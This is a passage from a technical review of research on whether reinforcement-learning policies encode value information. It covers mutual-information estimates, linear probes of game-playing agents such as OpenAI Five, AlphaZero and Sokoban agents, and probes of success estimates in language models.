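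These agents also suggest that a policy can encode which training level it is in without depending on that information. Separating PPG's networks raised the policy's share of level information from 70.0 to 75.5 per cent, whereas separating PPO's lowered it. Separate PPG still scored much better than shared PPO on both training and new levels, although shared PPO's share was only 65.2 per cent. Garcin and colleagues write that a large amount of level information implies an overfitted policy, but these results suggest a weaker relationship.

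Their repeat of the data-variety test from *PPG Reloaded* gives the best evidence on when a value loss adds value information, because they also estimated the information in the policy's features. They compared auxiliary batches 32 (PPG's usual setting), 16, 8 and 1 times the size of a PPO batch, with the same number of gradient updates.

Like the scores, value information in the policy's features rose only when the auxiliary batches were large and varied. Level information rose mainly because of the extra updates, whatever the batch size. So with small batches, repeatedly training the policy network on a value loss gave it more information about levels but no more about value. Evidently, we can't predict how much value information a policy's layers hold just by seeing in the training code that a value loss reached them.

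Garcin and colleagues' explanation is that varied data favours features that predict value the same way on every level. This is plausible, but their four quantities don't separate general from level-specific value information. Estimating value information within each level would be difficult, because 4,096 sampled steps across 200 levels are only about 20 per level.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The results for this experiment give the amount of value information, not its share of what the observations contain. If varied batches produced a better agent for some other reason, its returns would probably become more predictable, so its features would carry more value information. Repeating the comparison with compression efficiency would help separate these possibilities.

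### How auxiliary losses change the policy's features

Garcin and colleagues also added losses directly to the policy network. Besides MICo, these were dynamics prediction and advantage prediction. They also tried data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. The table gives the share of the observation's information that the policy's features kept, in per cent, for agents with separate networks:

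| Added to the policy network | PPO, value | PPO, level | PPG, value | PPG, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.1 ± 4 | 52.3 ± 3 | 94.1 ± 2 | 75.5 ± 2 |
| MICo | 98.6 ± 1 | 84.7 ± 2 | 95.4 ± 2 | 85.8 ± 2 |
| Dynamics prediction | 62.6 ± 12 | 61.3 ± 2 | 89.5 ± 4 | 71.2 ± 2 |
| Advantage prediction | 96.9 ± 2 | 53.2 ± 3 | 98.4 ± 1 | 63.3 ± 2 |
| Data augmentation | 89.1 ± 6 | 54.3 ± 3 | 91.3 ± 3 | 74.9 ± 2 |

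MICo is the clearest attempt to push value information into the policy's features. In PPO, it produced nearly complete value information, but it raised the share of level information far more, from 52 to 85 per cent, and lowered the share of action information from 99.9 to 87.5 per cent. Scores generally fell, which is a counterexample to the idea that a policy performs better the more value information it has. Any of the three changes could have lowered the scores, so the result doesn't show that value information itself is harmful.

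Dynamics prediction had roughly the opposite effect. Garcin and colleagues report that it generally increased the policy's action information and reduced the other three quantities. It also tended to improve the scores of PPG and DCPG. PPO was a partial exception, because its share of level information rose significantly, from 52 to 61 per cent. PPO's value share appeared to fall from 90 to 63 per cent, but the standard error was so large that they don't count the change as significant.

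Advantage prediction separates level information from value information better than the other losses. In PPG it reduced the share of level information from 75.5 to 63.3 per cent while the value share stayed high, as Raileanu and Fergus intended. But it made no noticeable difference to scores, which again suggests that level information isn't what limits these agents. Data augmentation changed the estimates little but raised scores for all three methods.

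The losses also interact in ways that are hard to explain. In PPO, adding advantage prediction to the policy had no effect on scores and adding MICo to the critic lowered them, but adding both improved scores sharply. The combination also reduced the value information in the observations, so Garcin and colleagues suggest that the policy's loss cancelled a bias introduced by the critic's loss. They tested many combinations, so this result would need to be replicated in an experiment designed to test it.

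### How far to trust the estimates

Nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information are unreliable for high-dimensional data. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a practical limit of about 20 dimensions, far fewer than a Procgen image has. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared exactly 4 bits of information, all of it from 10 underlying dimensions. The nearest-neighbour estimator returned between 1 and 2.8 bits, and neither increasing the sample from 256 to 16,384 pairs nor extrapolating to unlimited data produced the correct value.

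Garcin and colleagues got broadly the same results with other numbers of neighbours and other measures of distance. This rules out some accidental effects of the settings they chose, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because the estimates of Abdelaleem and colleagues were too low at every number of neighbours they tried.

Estimates of value and level information should have less error than those in that test, because a return is a single number and a level is a single label. The estimate of successive-state information is the least reliable, because it compares two high-dimensional sets of features. Its 96 per cent fall in the policy network looks too large. Two successive steps come from the same level, and the policy's features still kept about half of the level information, so the features at one step should be fairly informative about those at the next. The near-zero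 estimate is probably partly due to the estimator. Gorle and Weissman describe another source of error for pairs like these. They prove that when one variable nearly determines the other, a bias can persist as the sample grows if the dependence also becomes stronger.

Rescaling a feature can change the estimated mutual information, even though it loses no information and so leaves the true mutual information unchanged. The estimator uses distance to decide which steps are neighbours, and large features contribute more to that distance than small ones. In the earlier example of a network with two hidden units, a value loss enlarged a distance feature that was already decodable. If that network had also contained hundreds of other features, the same change could have raised its estimated value information.

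Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reaches a similar view of networks that sort inputs into classes, such as image classifiers. Geiger reviewed studies that reported a loss of information during training and found that their estimates often fitted a change in the geometry of the features better than a real loss. The 48 per cent fall in the critic's action information may likewise mean that differences between actions became small relative to other differences but did not disappear.

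Even an exact figure for mutual information wouldn't measure how easily a policy head could read the value. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that depends on what the reader can compute. For a reader with unlimited computation, a game image contains at least as much value information as any layer that processes it. A linear probe can extract far more from a later layer than from the image, because earlier layers have already recognised the agent, the goal and the obstacles. Compression efficiency doesn't account for this processing. A policy torso that keeps 90 per cent of the value information might encode it along one easily read direction or spread it across hundreds of features.

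For the same reason, an untrained network would be a useful comparison, but none of the paper's tables includes one. A random torso with wide enough layers may discard little information, so it might also keep a large share of the value information. If so, the 90 per cent share would show almost nothing about what training did.

*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a method that could measure what the torso adds. One probe receives a baseline representation and the features under study, another receives only the baseline, and the difference in their accuracy measures the usable information that the features add. With the game image as the baseline, this would test whether adding the policy network's features makes value easier to predict than it is from the image alone. Neither method tests whether the policy head uses the value information available to it.

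### Other benchmarks and off-policy agents

The percentage changes come from one method, PPO, on one benchmark. Garcin and colleagues also trained agents to control simulated robots in four tasks with videos playing in the background, and report that the policy and critic networks specialised there too. They trained only separate networks on these tasks, so the results can't confirm that separation increases the value information in a policy. On Procgen, the critic's extra training passes could explain some of the differences between the two networks, but in the robot tasks PPO's policy and critic made one pass each and still specialised.

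All of these agents are on-policy, meaning they learn from recently collected data, whereas off-policy agents such as SAC learn mostly from a large store of older experience. Nobody appears to have repeated Garcin and colleagues' measurements on an off-policy agent. Kachaev and colleagues compared shared and separate transformers in off-policy agents, but they measured performance, not what information the networks encode. The 2026 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still cites Garcin and colleagues on how the policy and critic networks specialise.

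Even if advantages transfer no value knowledge to the policy in PPO, the result might well be different in SAC. A SAC policy learns by adjusting its actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so each update carries detailed information about how the critic evaluates actions. An advantage in PPO is a single number for an action the agent has already taken. Knowledge could therefore pass from critic to policy more easily in SAC. Changes in behaviour would also affect SAC's training data more slowly, because new experience is only a small part of the replay buffer.

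## Probes of policies trained on games and control tasks

A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum of the activations can extract, a limit that Garcin and colleagues' estimates of mutual information don't have. Many policy heads are also linear, so a linear probe comes closer than those estimates to measuring what the policy could use.

### Fitting a probe for value

To fit a probe, a researcher freezes the trained agent and lets it play many episodes. At each step t, the researcher records the activations z_t of one layer and a target y_t, the value that the probe should predict. Ridge regression, a common method, then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

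$$\sum_t (w\cdot z_t + b - y_t)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights small, so that a probe with thousands of weights is less likely to fit accidents of the data. The usual score is the share of the target's variation that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

Here ŷ_t is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average target. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

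Researchers should score a probe on episodes they didn't use to fit it. Two successive frames of a game look almost the same and lead to almost the same return, so if one is in the fitting data and the other is in the test data, the probe can do well just by recognising the episode. Similarly, a claim about new game levels requires a test on levels the probe wasn't fitted to.

The simplest target for a probe is the return the agent went on to collect. This return doesn't depend on a critic, but it depends partly on chance. At the maze junction, for example, even a perfect estimate of the state value (7.33) differs from every return (8.1 or 6.56) by 0.77.

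The critic's output is less noisy, but it includes the critic's errors. If the critic has a linear head on the probed layer, a linear probe can also decode its output by construction. The true state value avoids both problems but is harder to obtain. Researchers can calculate it in small environments, but elsewhere they have to restart the game many times from the same state and average the returns.

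### What a probe's score has to beat

Suppose an agent plays a maze game with moving enemies, and a probe of its policy's last layer predicts the return with an R² of 0.80. The game and numbers in this example are invented.

| What the probe reads | R² (invented) |
|---|---|
| The policy's last layer | 0.80 |
| The true state (positions of the agent, goal and enemies) | 0.78 |
| The raw image | 0.35 |
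| The same layer in an untrained network | 0.50 |
| The number of steps since the episode began | 0.45 |
| The policy's last layer, with shuffled returns as targets | 0.00 |
| The last layer of a policy trained without a value loss | 0.79 |

The result of 0.80 is weak evidence that the policy contains a good estimate of its prospects, because a weighted sum of the positions already gives 0.78. A layer that records little more than the positions could therefore produce almost the same result. Using the policy's features instead of the positions reduces the unexplained variation from 22 per cent to 20 per cent, or by about a tenth.

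The raw image is a much weaker baseline, because a layer can beat it just by encoding the positions of the agent, the goal and the enemies.

If the agent has no memory, its state value is a function of the true state, so a flexible enough model of the positions could match any layer. An improvement over a linear model therefore shows only that the layer makes value easier to read, perhaps because it encodes the length of the route around the walls. Chance events can also make the improvement look smaller than it is. If they limit every predictor to an R² of 0.82, the policy's features explain half of the predictable variance that the linear model missed. Using the true state value as the target would remove this ambiguity, since a perfect probe could then reach 1.

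The untrained network shows how much a probe can extract from random processing. Elapsed time can predict returns because discounting makes the return rise as the agent approaches the goal, and a recurrent policy could count steps. The shuffled returns should give a score near zero, and a clearly higher score would suggest that the fitting and test data overlap.

The last row tests whether the value information in the policy's layers comes from the value loss. In this example, a linear probe does almost as well on a policy whose layers were never trained with a value loss, so the value loss added little that a linear probe can detect.

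Allchin uses a similar correction for probes that identify which of several hidden states an environment is in. The score is the probe's gain in accuracy over always guessing the most common state, divided by the largest gain possible. Allchin also fits a separate probe to random play, because an agent that keeps the environment in a few familiar states can make the state easier to predict.

### OpenAI Five's predictions of future events

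OpenAI Five defeated the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. In this game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy a building in each other's base. OpenAI Five controls its team's five heroes with five copies of one network, whose core is a 4,096-cell LSTM.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict later events in the game from the LSTM's state. The predictions included future gold, kills and deaths, which buildings a hero would help to destroy, and which team would win. These networks have hidden layers, so they can extract information that a linear probe would miss.

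OpenAI Five trained on 34-second stretches of play, most of which end before the outcome is known. Raiman and colleagues therefore computed prediction targets much as PPO estimates returns. The target for a building's destruction is 1 just before the event and slightly smaller at each earlier step. If the stretch ends before the building is destroyed, the predictor's own estimate at the end of the stretch replaces the unknown outcome.

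Raiman and colleagues tested the predictors on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. Predictors fitted to later versions of the agent found more of the coming attacks, and found them earlier. Accuracy for the team's own attacks peaked after about 10,000 versions, while accuracy for the enemy's attacks kept improving up to version 56,000. In a match against the champions, the predictors indicated an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. They conclude that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

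They don't compare these results with predictions from the raw observations, which would be a demanding baseline. Each hero's network receives about 16,000 numbers, including the positions and health of visible units and the time since the game began. If a hero is walking towards a weak tower, a simple model of these inputs might also predict an attack. The improvement over training suggests that learning made a difference, but stronger agents may also play more predictably. One comparison avoids this problem by replaying a single game through different versions of the network. The later the version, the closer its win predictions were to those of the agent that had played the game.

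Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a stop-gradient prevented every predictor except the win predictor from changing the LSTM. The win predictor's gradient reached the LSTM with a very small weight, which they attribute to historical reasons. The other predictors therefore worked like probes fit during training, and the win predictor was also a weak auxiliary loss.

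But a value loss trained the LSTM anyway. Berner and colleagues state that the policy and the value function share the network and its gradients, and that both outputs come from the LSTM's state. The weight on the value loss was between 0.25 and 1. Before some rescaling, the reward included 5 for winning, 2.25 to 4.5 for each enemy tower, small amounts for gold and a penalty for dying. The value head predicts the sum of future rewards, so it needs features that anticipate many of the same events that the small networks predict.

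We can't tell from OpenAI Five whether training on the policy loss alone would teach a policy to predict its success, because the value loss supervised a weighted sum of quantities similar to the future events being predicted. Raiman and colleagues describe the LSTM's information about these events as learned without explicit supervision, which is true of the individual predictions because they were behind a stop-gradient.

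Two of the predictions affected how the system played, through code outside the policy. A script used each hero's predicted wealth, relative to its teammates', to decide who should buy items for the team. Another program chose heroes before the match by comparing predicted chances of winning. Neither use shows that the policy head relied on the predictions when it chose actions.

### An independent evaluation of chess positions

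AlphaZero's policy and value heads share a torso of 20 blocks of layers. Both losses train the torso, so the value loss shaped every layer probed in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). The most relevant probe target was the position score from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function. This score estimates which side is better placed without using AlphaZero's value head.

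They fitted linear probes to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe weights to zero. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes of the activations after the tenth block predicted Stockfish's score with an R² above 0.75. Earlier in training, the R² was very low.

This design handles several of the controls well. Every version of the network was tested on the same positions, so the improvement can't come from AlphaZero reaching more predictable positions as it got better. The poor results early in training show that nearly random layers aren't enough for the probes to predict well. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random targets and to the network's input. The input lists the position of every piece, so it is close to a true-state baseline. Many of the human chess concepts tested were easier to predict from the trained layers than from the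 input.

They split the data by position rather than by game, which could let the probe recognise games. But they drew only about 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, so few test positions should have a close neighbour in the fitting data.

The probe's mistakes suggest that it detected more than a copy of Stockfish's formula. The probe rated 12 of the positions with the most extreme errors as better for White than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to their end, so its position score doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so it is more useful for its network to account for the capture.

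For some other concepts, such as threats, probe accuracy peaked in an early block and fell sharply in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in intermediate calculations and then discards it or encodes it differently. Probing only the last layer could therefore miss value information that earlier layers used.

They also tried to predict the value head's output from chess concepts, the reverse of probing a layer for value. The balance of material became useful for this prediction after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety and mobility after about 32,000. These results help explain the value head's estimates, but they don't show whether the policy head receives them. The estimates influence AlphaZero's moves through its search whether or not the policy head receives them.

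### Value as a count of steps in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent whose recurrent layers keep a set of activations for each square of the board. These layers feed 256 units, which feed both the policy and value heads. The value loss, with a weight of 0.25, trained all the shared layers.

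Their value probe predicted the critic's output with an R² between 0.977 and 0.997, depending on the layer, when it was given the whole board's activations. Averaging each type of activation over the board first gave almost the same result, between 0.952 and 0.995. A probe given one square at a time had an R² between 0.410 and 0.792.

High scores are unsurprising because the critic calculates its output from the last of these layers. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the whole-board probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. Other probes predicted the agent's future movements from the same activations, so the network contains the information needed for such a count.

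The game's rewards make this explanation plausible. Each step subtracts 0.1, placing a box adds 1, and finishing the puzzle adds another 10. With the agent's discount factor of 0.97, a state has a value of about 7.5 if the agent will place the last box in 10 steps, but only about 1.0 if it will take 40. A network that represents the agent's intended route therefore also contains most of the information about the state's value, as a network that encodes distance does in the maze.

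Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for separate values for competing plans, which the network would have to represent if the agent chose a plan by comparing them. They found no sign of these values in the single-square probes' predictions, and concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search this way. A different type of probe might still find them.

The reported results for the value probe don't include baselines that predict value from the observation or from elapsed time. Both could do well, since the number of boxes already on targets and the time spent on a puzzle help predict how many steps remain. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an observation baseline for probes of similar agents, but its probes predict planned movements rather than value.

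### Memorised countdowns in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent trained with PPO to play the platform game CoinRun. A single network with five convolutional layers outputs both the policy and the value estimate, so the value loss also trained the third layer, which is the one the paper studies. The only reward comes from collecting the coin at the end of a level, so the value estimate is a discounted probability of finishing the level.

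The article uses attribution instead of a fitted probe. Attribution estimates how much each feature in the hidden layer contributes to an existing output of the network. It showed that features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws influenced the value estimate. In one frame, the network misidentified a curved background shape as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent. In another, it misidentified the agent itself as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent. These errors lasted only one step each and didn't affect the agent's behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether the policy uses the estimate.

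A second agent, trained on only 100 levels, shows why probes need to control for elapsed time. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, and attribution highlighted irrelevant background objects. The article suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained, much as Raileanu and Fergus argue for the game Ninja. Agents trained on 100 levels finished over 99.9 per cent of their training levels but only about 62 to 64 per cent of new ones.

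A value probe of such a network could do very well on the training levels by reading the memorised countdown. A control that uses only elapsed time might not reveal this, because levels differ in length. A better control would also use the identity of the level. Testing the probe on new levels would also help, since the countdown should no longer work there.

### Probing separate policy networks

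The layers studied in the Dota 2, chess, Sokoban and CoinRun networks were all trained with a value loss. Two other sets of experiments probed policy networks that were separate from the critic.

The LessWrong post *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* compares a policy network and a value network from agents trained with PPO to play Pong. A method that searches for a value-like feature without being given any values found one in the value network but not in the policy network. Probes fitted to known values did find value information in the policy network.

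The positive result is weak because a fitted probe can use anything that correlates with value, such as the ball's position. The value estimates were also nearly constant until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could do well by detecting that the point was already lost. A better test would move the paddle progressively farther from the ball and check whether the probe's estimate fell before the agent missed.

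Leeftink and colleagues use a much stronger baseline, but they probe for the value gradient instead of the state value. They test whether training leads recurrent policies to track this gradient in their hidden states, which an optimal policy can do according to their proposition. Their PPO agents have separate parameters for the policy and the critic.

The task is to bring the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simple model of a nerve cell, to rest. The system has two variables, a voltage and a slower recovery variable. The agent observes only the voltage, so it needs memory to infer the recovery variable. Because the system is small, Leeftink and colleagues could calculate the optimal path and value gradient numerically for 500 starting points. They ran each trained policy from the same starting points and fitted a linear probe from its 64 hidden units to the optimal value gradient. They used 80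 per cent of the paths to fit the probe and the rest to test it.

For comparison, they also fitted a linear model from the true state to the value gradient. Its R² on the optimal paths was 0.870. They call this the linear ceiling, because a policy whose memory tracked the state perfectly, and contained nothing else, could do no better. They recalculated the ceiling for the states that each policy visited. The table shows averages over ten training runs for six types of recurrent layer:

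| Recurrent layer | R², reward only | Difference from ceiling | R², with gradient loss | Difference from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

(The GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The minGRU and minLSTM simplify these designs further, and the LRU and S6 update their memory with linear equations.)

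When trained for reward alone, only S6 was clearly above the ceiling. The GRU's R² of 0.87 is no better than that of a linear function of the true state. The LSTM was also the worst at tracking the state itself, which may explain much of its low score.

The action limits may explain why the policies didn't need to learn the gradient more precisely. Given the task's costs, the optimal action is −10 times the gradient's voltage component, cut off at −1 and +1. When that component is above 0.1 or below −0.1, the optimal action is full force, and its direction depends only on the component's sign. Similarly, the best choice for the agent with a fixed exit payoff depends only on which side of a threshold it is on.

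Leeftink and colleagues then added a loss that trains the policy's hidden state so that a linear function of it predicts the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the observation. A stop-gradient prevents the loss from updating the critic. The loss therefore distils the critic's value information into the policy network.

With this loss, every type of layer except the LRU was clearly above the ceiling. The LRU's R² barely changed, and its difference from the ceiling grew mainly because the ceiling fell for the states the LRU policy visited. The GRU's R² rose to 0.950, which means it explained nearly two-thirds of the variation that the linear model of the state had missed, compared with about a tenth in the invented example.

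With the loss, the hidden states also tracked the physical state better, again except in the LRU. Better tracking alone can't raise a score above the ceiling, so the hidden states must contain more than a linear copy of the state. They might contain the value gradient itself or other nonlinear functions of the state that help predict the gradient. Comparisons with an untrained recurrent network and with a nonlinear model of the state would help distinguish these possibilities.

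Leeftink and colleagues also tested whether the loss improves performance on harder tasks. It raised the GRU's returns on a running task that hides the robot's speed, at every loss weight they tried. On two simulated humanoid robots, it raised the average returns of the LSTM, GRU and S6 policies, though only slightly for S6. S6 had also improved least of the three in the probe results, which fits the idea that information about the value gradient helps the policy. But the comparison covers only three types of layer, and the probes and returns were measured on different tasks. The loss may also have helped by training a better memory of the robot's physical state, whether or not the policy used the value gradient.

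## Success estimates in language models trained without a value loss

Most of the game-playing networks that researchers have probed for success estimates were trained with a value loss. Language models make a useful comparison because many are trained with reinforcement learning but no critic. If a probe can predict success from the layers of such a model, the information can't have come from a value loss.

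A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. In the training discussed here, a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the state value is the probability that the model will answer correctly. Before the model starts its answer, this is its success rate on the question.

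Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that has no critic, has the model answer each question several times and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25 before any rescaling.

GRPO doesn't train any network to predict value. However, the policy still learns from rewards, and it may already have learned which questions are hard from the large amount of text it was trained on beforehand.

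### A probe in place of the critic

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replace the critic with a linear probe of the policy, a method they call POISE (policy optimization with internal state value estimation). It amounts to a shared torso with a stop-gradient on the value loss, because fitting the probe does not change the language model.

The probe reads one of the model's answers through three kinds of input:

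- the average activations of one layer over the last few tokens of the question
- the average activations of the same layer over the last few tokens of the model's reasoning
- three averages of the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

The probe is trained to predict the average reward of the model's other answers to the same question. It therefore learns to predict the model's success rate on that question, not the outcome of the particular attempt it reads.

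Choi and colleagues first tested the probe on four models and five datasets, without using it for training. They compared it with a critic of the policy's size, which started as a copy of the policy and learned to predict success from the question. Both had 4,096 training examples. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the average reward of eight answers to new questions, with the critic's result first and the probe's second:

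| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math (maths) | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.66 |
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.81 |
| AceCoder (coding) | 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| ToolDial (tool use) | 0.44 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.84 |
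| IF-RLVR (following instructions) | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.67 |

The probe had a higher correlation than the critic in 18 of the 20 cases and a lower average error in 16. The probe's predicted success rates were off by 0.12 to 0.23 on average. For Qwen3-4B on DAPO-Math, the average error was 0.14 for the probe and 0.26 for the critic.

This comparison favours the probe, because the critic sees only the question while the probe also sees an attempt to answer it. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B on maths questions, Choi and colleagues gave the probe one kind of input at a time:

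| What the probe reads | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the question | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Activations on the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Entropy | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Length of the answer | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Question, reasoning and entropy together | 0.83 | 0.12 |

When the probe read only the question, its correlation was 0.57, lower than the critic's 0.68 on DAPO-Math. Most of the probe's lead therefore seems to come from reading an attempt. The critic may also have had too few examples to train so many parameters. Its correlation of 0.06 for Qwen3-4B on coding suggests it had learned almost nothing there.

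Entropy alone did nearly as well as all the inputs together. Since entropy can be calculated from the model's output probabilities, much of the prediction doesn't require access to the hidden layers. The output probabilities of the maze policy described earlier also carry value information, because that policy is less decisive when the goal is farther away. Choi and colleagues also found that the probe worked about equally well on every layer they tried, including the first, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.83. But the probe received the entropy in all of these tests, so the results don't show that every layer contains the same value information.

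### Training with the probe's estimates

A baseline mustn't depend on the action, which here is the whole answer, so the probe's estimate from an answer can't be the baseline for that same answer. POISE therefore has the model write two answers to each question and uses the probe's estimate from each as the baseline for the other. When Choi and colleagues skipped this exchange, the average score on seven maths benchmarks was 40.7 per cent instead of 50.1.

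In the main experiment, they trained two models on questions from six fields, including maths, code and science. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks:

| Method | Baseline for each answer | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | Reward of the other answer | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO, a refined version of GRPO | Average reward of eight answers | 56.8 | 48.0 |
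| PPO | Estimates from a separate critic | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | Probe's estimate from the other answer | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE had the best average for both models, but it led PPO by less than one point. The probe stayed about equally accurate throughout Qwen3-4B's training, as Choi and colleagues kept refitting it to the changing policy.

OLMo is the clearest case of a policy without a value loss. POISE starts from a version of OLMo saved just before OLMo's developers applied reinforcement learning with checked answers, and POISE doesn't train the policy to predict value either. A policy like this can evidently supply estimates good enough to replace a critic. But the training program uses these estimates, so the result doesn't show that the policy uses them when it writes an answer.

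### Value neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) investigated how many of a layer's activations a probe needs. The paper calls each number in a layer's output a neuron.

They trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, using TD learning on the rewards for the model's answers. They then ranked the model's neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input.

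They tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC barely fell when the probe was limited to 1 per cent of the neurons, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons.

The predictions were modestly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, using the best number of neurons in each case. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Predictions made at the end of the answer mostly had an AUROC above 0.8 on another maths benchmark.

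The state value cancels out of the softmax policy formula that Xu and colleagues use to motivate their search, so the formula gives little reason to expect a policy to encode the state value separately.

### What removing the neurons did

To test whether these neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B called SimpleRL-Zoo, which solves 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a maths benchmark, when left intact. The table gives the percentage it solved after they removed different sets of neurons of the same size:

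| Neurons removed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
| Random neurons | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

Removing the value neurons from layer 2 also lowered scores on two other reasoning benchmarks, by 40 and 16 percentage points. The score rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another. Xu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

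The neurons clearly matter for solving maths problems, but this may have nothing to do with predicting success. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should still do algebra, so a fall to 1.2 per cent suggests that the model lost something more basic. Performance on the factual questions may have fallen less because their answers are short, which leaves fewer steps at which the damaged model can go wrong. The experiment also removes neurons instead of raising or lowering a success estimate, so it can't show that the policy uses one.

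Xu and colleagues point out two other possible problems. A probe fitted to different answers might select different neurons, and the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. When they removed several known types of outlier in layer 2, the MATH500 score fell by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons, so overlap with those outliers is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

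### Before and after reinforcement learning

SimpleRL-Zoo was trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Xu and colleagues don't name the algorithm, so their description doesn't show whether the model was trained with a critic. Their comparison with the original Qwen-2.5-7B, which hadn't gone through this reinforcement learning, is more informative.

They fitted value probes to the original model and to two other versions of it, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero. PPO-Zero's name suggests that it was trained with a critic, but they don't say whether the critic shared layers with the policy. About 44 per cent of the original model's value neurons were also value neurons in SimpleRL-Zoo, and about 45 per cent were in PPO-Zero. Random sets would overlap by 1 per cent, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created all of the trained models' value neurons.

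This overlap is weaker evidence about the value information itself, because even a probe that predicts success badly has a top 1 per cent of neurons, and probes might favour the same neurons for reasons unrelated to value. However, the value neurons overlapped hardly more than chance with the neurons that best predict the next token, which counts against the second explanation. To show that success was already decodable, Xu and colleagues would need to compare the probes' accuracy on the three models, as well as the neurons the probes selected.

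### Hard questions and failing attempts

Probes that predict a language model's success might only be detecting how hard the question is. This is still value information, because the state value at the start of an answer is the model's success rate on that question. But a success estimate found halfway through an answer may not reflect how that attempt is going.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with two programming tasks. A language-model agent attempts each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor based only on these success rates gives every attempt at the same task the same score.

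There are 100 ways to pair a successful attempt with a failed one. In 18 of these pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so the predictor gives them equal scores and each pair counts as half correct. In the other 82, it is right 81 times. Its AUROC is therefore (9 + 81)/100 = 0.90, although it knows nothing about any individual attempt. In general,

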